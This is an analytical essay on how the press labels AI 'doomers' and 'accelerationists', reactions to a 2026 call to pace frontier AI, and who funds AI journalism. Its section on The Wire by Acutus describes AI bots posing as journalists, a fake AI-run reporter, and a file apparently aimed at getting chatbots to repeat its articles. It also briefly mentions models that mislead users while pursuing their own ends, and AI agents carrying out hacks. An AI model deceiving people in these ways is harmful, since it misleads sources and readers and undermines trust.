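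The origin of "doomer" is less clear, and the people it describes mostly did not choose it. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *some reasons to not say doomer* that the word may have started without malice but now sounds like the "boomer" of "OK boomer". The contributor had assumed that it meant someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 80 percent, then asked a few people at a party and heard several different definitions. This was a small, informal sample, but if people who discuss AI risk for pleasure cannot agree on what a doomer is, readers of a headline are unlikely to know which meaning the writer intends.

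Accelerationists also say "decel", short for "decelerationist". Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* described both "doomer" and "decel" as insults for people who want caution, and suggested that "decel" plays on "incel". "Decel" has spread less widely. The Economist, Fortune and Axios articles discussed below all use "doomer" and never "decel", perhaps because it is more obviously an insult.

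In the early days one person could identify with both camps. In an August 2023 post that Dazed reproduced, Emmett Shear, a technology executive who briefly ran OpenAI three months later, wrote that he was a doomer and also "basically e/acc" on everything except building human-level AI.

### From quotation marks to plain nouns

He got the job because OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 without a clear explanation. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* acknowledged that the reasons were unclear, but presented the crisis as the most dramatic sign of a divide between "doomers", who see an existential risk and want stricter rules, and "boomers", who stress progress. The article defined both words and put them in quotation marks when they first appeared, but dropped the quotation marks in the next paragraph and later described regulators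 as receptive to "the doomers' argument".

The two-camp scheme already fit poorly in that article. It described doomers as early leaders with deep pockets and proprietary models, and boomers as smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. It made exceptions for Meta, an enormous company that had released its models openly, and for Apple, which hardly mentioned AI at all. Altman seemed to sympathize with both groups. The article also said that boomers hold the worldview of effective accelerationism. It listed the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as apparent sympathizers because they had argued for less restrictive regulation, but many people want light rules without wanting technology to develop as fast as possible.

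The divide may not have caused the crisis. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel investigated the crisis for The Atlantic, and the programmer Simon Willison thought their reporting strongly supported the theory of a deep disagreement between commercial speed and cautious research (Willison 2023, *20th November 2023*). Shear, who arranged the talks that brought Altman back, later said he saw no significant difference between what Altman and the board believed about the danger, and that the dispute had nothing to do with it. These conflicting accounts come from people with unusually good access.

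A reporter can also describe the two camps and tell readers who drew the line between them. Dodds opens *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a feature for The Independent, by setting champions of progress against forces of doom, then immediately identifies this framing as the recruitment pitch of effective accelerationism.

Officials began using this vocabulary in 2025. That August David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, Lichtenberg (2025) put "doomer" in quotation marks in Fortune's headline and first sentence, but then wrote of "doomer fears" in his own voice. He also covered Sacks's dismissal of mass job losses as part of the same debate, so a reader could easily conclude that anyone who worries about jobs is a doomer.

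On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage, through a strategy of "fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, attributed the charge to Sacks in its Bloomberg headline. Three days later Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, referred in Semafor to "the accelerationists in the White House", plainly including Sacks. Yet in August Lichtenberg had placed Sacks near the middle, between the optimism of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the worries of Amodei. Sacks had called the state of AI "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold. Whether reporters count him as an accelerationist seems to depend on whether they are writing about jobs or regulation.

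By November Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires. When alarm about AI rose again in September 2026, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Basu (2026) reported this for Axios in *I am the Hoax Buster*, under a headline about "Trump's war on AI doomers". Basu kept quotation marks for "Doomer Industrial Complex" but used "AI doomerism" without them, and concluded that Trump "has been an AI accelerationist from the start", without defining "doomerism" or "accelerationist". Basu also wrote of "the AI safety panic". The word "panic" implies that people are more afraid than the danger warrants, which is the point in dispute.

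In the usual account of how a label spreads, insiders coin it, officials adopt it, and reporters quote the officials and finally drop the quotation marks. These articles fit that account only roughly, since The Economist dropped the quotation marks almost two years before Sacks's August post. Sacks and Trump probably gave political reporters a reason to use the word, because a story about an attack has to name its target. The definition also disappeared over time, as The Economist told its readers what a doomer was and Axios did not.

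### What people say about their labels

*some reasons to not say doomer* mainly objects that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can change their mind when the evidence changes, but has to defend the view once it marks them as a member of a tribe. It concedes that a short word is useful and suggests "AI pessimist", or a longer description such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom". Amodei also rejects "doomerism".

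Accelerationists have less reason to object to their label. Prospect described a billionaire who happily calls himself one. A headline that pairs the two words therefore looks even-handed, but one camp chose its name and the other was named by its opponents. The balance may be shifting, because critics now use "accelerationist" too. In Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026), a senior industry source complained that "most of the administration is accelerationist" and doubted that Trump understood the technology. The same source named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the most worried people around the president. The phrase "the accelerationists in the White House" would hide that disagreement.

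"Effective altruist" has become a third label. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the effective altruist", and the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted. Readers learn little about policy from the label, since some groups linked to the movement want to pause AI development while others pay for research inside AI companies.

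### People who fit neither side

Anthropic warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and also builds some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Calling its leaders doomers leaves out the systems it builds, and calling it an AI giant tends to leave out its warnings. The tech critic Dave Karpf supplied some of the missing context in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

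Critics disagree about whether AI companies' fear of the technology is sincere. Sacks thinks it is a commercial tactic. Albergotti thinks that people like Amodei "aren't faking it", a judgement he bases on years of covering companies, not on any test of their sincerity. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quoted, agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but considers that worse, because their example makes it acceptable for anyone to build AI. Salon (2024) argued that doomers had done more to accelerate AI than the accelerationists had, by popularizing the idea of human-level AI and going to work for the leading companies. Anthropic itself sought common ground with the administration. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei answered Sacks by aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance's call for beneficial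 AI.

Other people reject the division into two camps. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. The scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres group effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and several technological philosophies under the name TESCREAL. The billionaire in Prospect's article embraced that name as well. To these critics, many doomers and accelerationists belong to the same intellectual tradition, and a story that quotes one of each as opposites leaves out the critics of that tradition.

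Some opponents of regulation accept much of its aim. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that Sacks told the companies he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were that frightening. He objected to an exemption from antitrust law, which he thought would let them form a cartel, and to an approval process that would replace product liability. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because China would catch up, but also spoke of "making sure the models are safe". A reporter who described both men as against AI safety would be roughly right about their view of the remedy but wrong about their view of the goal.

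The table shows where eight people stood in mid-September 2026. It draws on statements that the Los Angeles Times and Karpf published and on three roundups of reactions to Amodei's essay: The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

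| Person | On slowing down | On who should control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the gains in capability without halting training | Outside evaluators first, then coordination among companies and countries |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees | Welcomes federal rules, but would start without them |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Rival companies review each other's models before release |
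| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, but the details need work | An industry-wide standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Backs independent auditors | Not "a handful of entities"; open-source models must thrive too |
| David Sacks, presidential adviser | Companies may slow down if they think they should | No approval process and no antitrust exemption |
| Mike Johnson, House speaker | No moratorium | Safe models, without smothering innovation |
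| Dave Karpf, critic | Agrees that the commercial race is dangerous | Not the industry itself |

The Indian Express summed up the reactions as a deep divide between people who want governments to police AI and people who think regulation would crush competition. The positions in the table do not fit neatly into these two camps. Altman wants federal rules but would not wait for them, Nadella worries about concentrated power and still backs auditors, and Amodei wants the government to relax one kind of law so that companies can cooperate.

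Readers can't infer a person's view of pacing from the word "accelerationist" either. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) supports pacing on the grounds that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants AI to arrive quickly may support pacing because they think a disaster would be the surest way to delay it.

### Coverage of the September calls

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September 2026. The first headlines were mostly plain. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), in Axios, and *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), in The American Conservative, described the event in nearly the same words. By Sunday, Axios had published a stronger claim in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), which said the four biggest labs had a new stance of putting safety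 over growth.

"Hit the brakes" was an overstatement. Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which The Business Times quoted along with a caution that nobody knew how far the companies would go. The firm commitment that weekend was narrower, with Anthropic and then OpenAI promising outside evaluators the same access as employees. ABC News carried a wire story with a more accurate headline, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), which continued "Putting it into practice is harder".

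The call for a slowdown was not entirely new. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised slowing or suspending development in June, that Altman had said something similar in late July, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for a deliberate pace. Sharma explained why Amodei now supports a slowdown after seeing little sense in one in 2023. Amodei thought the models of that time could not act coherently on their own or do much damage. He thinks the new ones can, and that an extra year or two of safety work might now substantially reduce the risk. Readers need that reasoning to judge the proposal, and they cannot get it from a headline about brakes.

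After Trump replied on Monday, much of the coverage turned to the parties. The Washington Examiner's summary of *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) claimed that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind the AI companies. That leaves out John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, who was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Los Angeles Times headline said Democratic leaders were panicking, but the story described Barack Obama asking for "a very public conversation" and Hillary Clinton proposing a commission.

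Some coverage focused on motives. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reported Sacks's suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning went viral days before Amodei's essay. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* treated the whole campaign as a doomer project to create a cartel, with Altman helping. The cartel concern deserves an answer, since heavy compliance costs tend to favour large firms. Whether anyone planned the resignation matters much less because, as Alberto argued, the companies' AI agents had already carried out real hacks.

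### The case for the shorthand

Reporters have little space, and the best defence of the labels is that they often describe a real disagreement. Albergotti called it a "real, philosophical divide" about the nature of the technology, with one side expecting gradual improvement and the other expecting AI that may learn to improve itself. Some people apply the labels to themselves. The labels also work for a few prominent figures. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he had no concerns about the pace of AI and worried only about losing, so a reader who knew only that he was an accelerationist would have guessed his reply to Amodei.

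This defence holds best for the question of speed. It fails on who should make the rules, what they should cover and how much anyone should trust the companies, which are the questions legislators vote on. Shear once proposed a four-way scheme that is nearly as brief. It sorts people by whether they want to speed up or slow down and by whether they expect AI to have a moderate or a world-shattering effect, so it includes the skeptics who expect neither doom nor a boom. It still leaves out Karpf's question about who is in charge. For a story about a bill, a reporter would do better to write what each person wants the bill to do, which usually takes about ten words.

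### The charge that coverage favours alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose work Sacks cited against the "Doomer Industrial Complex", thinks the press has the opposite fault from the one safety advocates complain about. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published in Freethink, she argued that reporters present a false choice between utopia and apocalypse, focus mostly on apocalypse, and rarely explain that the rationalist and effective altruist movements produced and funded many of the warnings.

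Her strongest evidence is an analysis of British coverage in early 2023, which found that only 13 percent of headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The figure is striking, but it covers only headlines, in one country, during the excitement after ChatGPT's release. The other headlines were not necessarily about extinction, since they could have concerned lawsuits, cheating in schools or product launches. The counts of full articles in the previous section show neither a consistent lean towards bad news nor much attention to extinction.

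Weiss-Blatt also cites a Guardian writer who reported that his piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on best cases, and a Microsoft executive who said that a New York Times story about a disturbing chatbot conversation was among the paper's most read ever. These are anecdotes about individual articles, and the chatbot story was not about extinction. They support her explanation of why editors might favour alarm, and several of the journalists she interviewed agreed that threatening news attracts more attention, but this evidence doesn't measure what editors published. She also writes that the mood had since moved from threat towards opportunity, so if there was a tilt, it was not constant.

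Her complaint about missing context is also an impression, because she reports finding little in-depth coverage of the funders but did not count the stories. Her request for more context is still reasonable. Readers should know about Anthropic's share sale, and also that, by her account, the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. By November 2025, at least one business magazine was covering the subject. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), published in Fortune, named the donors, relayed Weiss-Blatt's estimate that they had spent over $1 billion, and printed replies. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, said that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss rather than the dangers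 the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donations can hardly explain most of the public's distrust.

Sacks's evidence for that explanation was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap cannot show what the donors' money did, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how free their newspapers are.

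*The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) argues that a documentary is not balanced just because it puts Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom it describes as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a reviewer quoted in the piece points out, and Hinton and Bengio have signed statements of the worry he represents. Weiss-Blatt has a good point that viewers should hear about his proposal to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike, and that the film's interviewers should have challenged their guests more. But whether the balance is false depends on how expert opinion divides, and comparing the credentials of one guest from each side does not show that.

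Her use of "doomer" also shows how broad the term is. In December 2025 she applied it to the rhetoric of Stop AI, a small protest group with little money that had expelled a co-founder after he allegedly assaulted another member. OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over threats he reportedly made. Less than a year later, Dossier placed OpenAI's chief executive among the doomers' allies.

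## Who pays for AI journalism and for what looks like it

Some of the donors whom Sacks and Weiss-Blatt blame for public fear of AI also pay journalists to cover it. AI companies give newsrooms money too, mainly for software and engineers. In 2026, a website that attacked supporters of AI regulation passed off machine-written articles as independent reporting. A story isn't wrong because an interested party paid for it, but a donor can set the agenda without editing any story, by paying for coverage of one subject and not another. Checking each story for accuracy will not detect this influence.

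### Reporters on a nonprofit's payroll

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson started in 2022, trains journalists and pays them to work in other organizations' newsrooms. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month course and then spend nine months as reporters at a host outlet, sometimes with a second year. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000 and are somewhat higher for senior fellows. Hosts have included Time, Bloomberg, the Guardian, the Verge and NBC News. The program has an obvious attraction for editors because Tarbell pays the reporters. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed out that NBC News took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs.

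The same article names the main funders, the largest of which is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz signed the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. All three funders have ties to effective altruism, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists family foundations, such as that of Robert and Virginia Shiller.

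In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center argued that advanced AI could arrive within 5 to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism, loss of control or mass unemployment. It said that few journalists have studied the evidence for such risks and that newsrooms "will likely fail to cover AI with the urgency required" unless someone intervenes. It wants reporters to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change. The appeal does not recommend any law, but its premise is close to the safety position, and its examples of what investigations should expose are the industry's lobbying over SB 1047 and the super PAC network Leading the Future.

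The center's main safeguard is what journalists call a firewall, a rule that keeps donors out of decisions about coverage. Crosson describes two, one between donors and the center's work and one between the center and the newsrooms. The center also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. The Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the Verge's parent company confirmed that the outlets' own editors direct the fellows. The model is conventional in nonprofit news. AJI, the institute behind the news site NOTUS, follows a common standard that lets a newsroom accept donations for a particular topic if it keeps full control of the coverage.

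Firewalls of this kind protect individual stories, but without the donor a newsroom might have had no one on the AI beat, and the firewalls don't cover who gets the job. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom meets them. The center says it looks for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but much of the dispute between the safety and acceleration positions is about what a good understanding of AI is.

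### The complaint to NBC News and the review of fellows' stories

In the autumn of 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the nonprofits in it was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then added a disclosure to the article without announcing the change.

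OpenAI had a point, because readers should have known from the start that an organization with a grievance in the story also helped fund the reporter's employer. But by Tani's account, the company objected to the funding, not the reporting, and Crosson replied that it was trying to discredit the journalism "instead of addressing the factual findings". A missing disclosure gives readers a reason to check a story more carefully, but it doesn't show that the story is wrong.

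Tani disclosed that Semafor itself had hosted a fellow and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He thought that Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but that editors should think twice about accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view, because trust in the media is so low. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

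The Washington Examiner made the broader charge that donors were paying for stories that amplified their own concerns. It reviewed the articles of the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics, though it acknowledged that fellows had also written a handful of favourable stories. Its examples fit the charge poorly. They include deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, the energy that data centers use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Nearly all of these belong to the present-harms position, and newspapers without Tarbell money cover them constantly. Only one example, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to what the safety donors fear most. The review is decent evidence that fellows write a lot of critical articles, but the Examiner published no count and did not compare the fellows with staff reporters covering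 AI at the same outlets, who might have written just as many.

Praise for the program is no stronger as evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, commented under the fundraising appeal that Tarbell's reporters asked better questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with, but he was recommending a $10,000 donation to the center at the time.

### From fellowships to whole desks

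The Tarbell Center is now shifting its grants from individual reporters to institutions. It plans to give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first recipient is National Public Radio (NPR). NPR will get $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk that covers how AI intersects with politics, money and power. Other grants will mostly range from $50,000 to $500,000, compared with a maximum of $20,000 under the older program for individual reporters.

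Abu-Fadel also put Tarbell's earlier grants at about $400,000 over four years, which is hard to reconcile with the center's own plan to distribute $350,000 in 2025 alone. By either figure, the new fund is a large increase.

Larger grants raise questions that the firewalls do not fully resolve. Newton had worked with the center before, through his newsletter Platformer, and Roose said the center had not interfered with editorial decisions. The opportunities site Creative Writing News lists Newton and Shakeel Hashim, who edits the center's publication, on what it calls an independent panel that judges Tarbell's smaller reporting grants. Nothing suggests that Newton had a say in the award to his podcast, but readers would probably want to know that he has judged grants for the same center that awarded one to his podcast.

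Funders' choice of topics also matters. Tarbell's priorities for the new fund include reporting on the leading AI companies and on how those companies and allied political groups influence politics and regulation. That wording covers both Anthropic and OpenAI but seems to leave out foundations such as Coefficient Giving, whose influence on AI policy Weiss-Blatt says the press neglects. The Pulitzer Center offers up to $25,000 for investigations of AI in policing, healthcare, hiring, welfare and surveillance, as Otoibhi reports in *Pulitzer Center opens applications for AI Accountability Fellowships*, so it favours stories about present harms. A newsroom that accepts both grants may cover AI thoroughly and still have nobody looking at, for instance, what state AI laws cost small firms.

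A pooled fund can weaken the link between a donor and a story. Press Forward, a coalition of journalism donors, has invested nearly $600 million in news organizations, and its Chicago chapter collected almost $1 million from 12 donors for immigration reporting and divided it among 12 outlets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026). This makes it hard for any one donor to pressure a particular newsroom. But the fund's purpose still determines the subject. Tarbell is already a kind of pool, and critics complain that most of its large donors share a worldview.

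### What OpenAI and Microsoft pay for

The AI industry funds newsrooms mainly through two nonprofits that support local news, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. OpenAI has renewed its support for both, at different times and without Microsoft.

| Announced | Who pays | Recipient | Cash | Product credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million | Up to $5 million |
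| October 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft, in equal shares | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $3 million |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million |

Microsoft has not decided whether to continue after its current funding ends in 2027, as Abu-Fadel reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

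Almost none of this money pays anyone to report on AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* described the original plan, under which each of the first five newsrooms received $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years. The Seattle Times planned to use AI for advertising sales, and Chicago Public Media for transcription and translation. At the Philadelphia Inquirer, which Lenfest owns, the specialist built a chatbot that searches the paper's archive, and two other newsrooms later adapted it. The credits let newsrooms use the companies' AI without paying for it. The Inquirer recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about 5 cents each, or roughly $13,500. Its technology chief said he would much rather do that with credits than "on my own dime".

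It is less clear what OpenAI gets in return. In Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, Tom Rubin, its head of intellectual property, said the company regards these deals as part of its mission, not as a commercial necessity. The Lenfest deal includes no licensing terms, and Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program* (2024) reported that OpenAI would get no direct access to the newsrooms' archives. Still, the company gains goodwill in an industry where the New York Times and eight other newspapers are suing it over copyright. Newsrooms may also build tools on its products, and would then have to pay for the service or rebuild the tools when the credits run out.

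The efforts also reach journalism students. OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it would give more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to graduate students and faculty at two journalism schools, and listed training sessions it had held at the conferences of four journalists' associations. Future reporters may come to know AI mainly as a useful tool from a helpful company, which could make them better informed about AI and more comfortable with the company.

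The main safeguard here is that a nonprofit intermediary chooses the recipients. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* calls for editorial independence that is "both real and perceived". Lenfest refuses to fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing. That condition protects journalists' jobs and perhaps the quality of their work, but it doesn't address how a newsroom covers OpenAI.

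Readers also need to know whose money a particular newsroom received, because the name of a program can mislead. ProPublica has two engineers through the Lenfest program, which OpenAI and Microsoft support, but the money for those positions comes from Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Axios has a direct deal with OpenAI, which helps pay for the newsroom's expansion into several cities and can use part of its archive. Axios disclosed this under its story about the July renewal and stated that it keeps editorial independence. That disclosure would be just as useful to readers of its political stories about AI.

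### Whether the money changes coverage

Critics of the two kinds of funding fear different effects. Funding from donors close to the safety position might lead to too many alarming stories, which anyone could find and count. Support from AI companies might lead an editor who depends on free software to drop a story about the supplier, which is hard to document because readers would not know about it. The American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* measures the program's value by money raised, time saved and audiences reached. These measures would not detect whether a newsroom had become gentler towards OpenAI.

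Neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner cites a study of whether funding changes AI coverage, and the argument so far rests on individual stories and who paid for them. A fair test of Tarbell would compare a fellow's articles with those of staff reporters on the same desk, and with the desk's output before the fellow arrived. To test the effect of industry money, researchers could compare stories about OpenAI at newsrooms that won Lenfest grants with stories at newsrooms that applied and were turned down. The Seattle Times and the San Francisco Standard take part in the Lenfest program and also appear among Tarbell's partners, so one newsroom could employ an engineer paid partly by an AI company and a reporter paid partly by that company's critics.

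### The Wire by Acutus

Tarbell and Lenfest work with newsrooms whose editors readers can identify. The Wire by Acutus, a website that launched on 29 December 2025, named no editors, reporters or owner and called its articles "expert-sourced journalism". In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI regulation, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" about an AI bill in Tennessee. He found it odd and passed it to Tyler Johnston, who published his findings in Model Republic as *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026). Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, which Johnston runs. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* identifies The Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston also says that the same political operation had targeted him personally through an anonymous social media account.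 He is therefore a party to the dispute, so it helps to separate what others could check from what he inferred.

The evidence of automation is strong. Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly so, and only three articles as human. Detectors can be wrong, and Pangram's near-zero rate of false positives is the company's own claim. But Johnston also read the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser, which contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background that the AI should use in writing, and references to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent".

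Anyone could also open the site's database, which recorded how each article passed through an automated review. Software scored the drafts on things like the accuracy of quotations and flagged problems. Typically, 44 seconds passed between the first problem being resolved and the last, and the site published the article about 10 seconds later. The software's overall verdict was that 42 of the 94 articles needed revision, but the site published them anyway.

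Johnston found no trace of a reporter named Michael Chen at the site and concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* adds that the same "Chen" had written in February to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, was taken in. He wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with a group of "independent journalists".

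A site can use AI for drafting without deceiving readers. *Editorial standards and ethics*, the rules of Tarbell's publication Transformer, states that its journalists use AI in research, drafting and editing and then check the results. The rules also name Coefficient Giving as the main funder and set out the view that AI might soon reshape society and could pose large risks. Readers can allow for that outlook because Transformer discloses it, whereas Acutus hid its owner and invented a reporter.

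### How far the trail leads

The evidence linking Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, is stronger than the evidence linking it to OpenAI. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. An Acutus article quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection to him. Other articles favoured the interests of Novus clients, including the pharmaceutical industry's trade group. Novus plausibly ran the site, though Johnston found no document showing that it did.

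Novus also lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, as a client, and the chief executive of Targeted Victory co-founded Leading the Future. These public facts do not show what Novus does for Targeted Victory. Johnston presented no payment, contract or message that connects Leading the Future to any Acutus article. Only about 15 percent of the articles concerned AI. Those articles repeated arguments that the super PAC's allies make, such as criticism of states that regulate AI, but a public relations firm could have published them to please a client or because its president agreed with them. OpenAI's link to the articles is more indirect, since its tie to Leading the Future is money from OpenAI's president.

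Johnston's wording varies. His headline says that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. In the article, he first writes that the super PAC "may be using" it, "if I'm right", but a few sentences later he writes that OpenAI itself "now appears to be funding" a sham news organization. Futurism called the links "not a smoking gun". PauseAI, which Acutus had attacked, was less cautious, writing that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* also went further, describing the site as backed by large companies and super PACs as if that were settled. Yet it reported that Leading the Future and OpenAI had distanced themselves from the site, and it conceded that they might be telling the truth. It does not quote either denial, so readers cannot tell whether the two denied paying for the site, knowing about it, or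 both.

The site seems to have failed as propaganda. Plagiarism Today found that it had almost no readers and had published nothing new since it was exposed. But it could still do harm without an audience. John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns for AI safety, suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. Acutus then named the clients of his unrelated video business and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Johnston also noticed that the site gave AI companies' web crawlers generous access and included a file written for language models to read. Someone may have hoped that chatbots would repeat its articles, but it is unknown whether any did.

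### Paid influencers

The connection to Leading the Future is firmer in a social media campaign. Johnston describes Build American AI as the super PAC's advocacy arm. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relied on reporting by WIRED, described a campaign linked to the group that pays influencers to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress threatens jobs, data privacy and national security. Many accelerationists sincerely believe this, and Trump makes the China argument openly. The problem is that people who hear it from a favourite influencer will probably take it as that person's own opinion unless the post mentions the payment. Plagiarism Today, citing The Midas Project, described payments to influencers as undisclosed.

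Build American AI has also claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, but Johnston says it built that list through extensive paid advertising. People who responded to an ad may well agree with it, but a reporter who cites that number as a sign of public opinion should also mention who bought the ads.

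## AI policy covered as an election contest

Leading the Future, whose advocacy arm paid those influencers, exists mainly to influence elections. Its fight with a rival network over seats in Congress gave political reporters a contest with money on both sides and a winner on a known date, which had been rare in AI policy.

### From fake voices in 2024 to policy in 2026

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary. Incidents like this probably account for much of the AI news in that year's presidential election. The parties differed on policy, since the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. But when Kamala Harris debated Trump in September, she mentioned AI only in passing, as a race America should win, which left reporters little to quote.

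It is hard to tell how far coverage of AI fakes crowded out coverage of AI policy. Allaham and colleagues' sample covers most of the campaign but has no category for elections. Other researchers counted the fakes themselves. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by WIRED in 2024, and found no intent to deceive in half of them. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, identified 16 fakes that spread widely during the British general election that July, and 11 across the French and European Parliament elections. These numbers are small for a danger that many people had expected to be large, but they do not measure how many stories warned of it.

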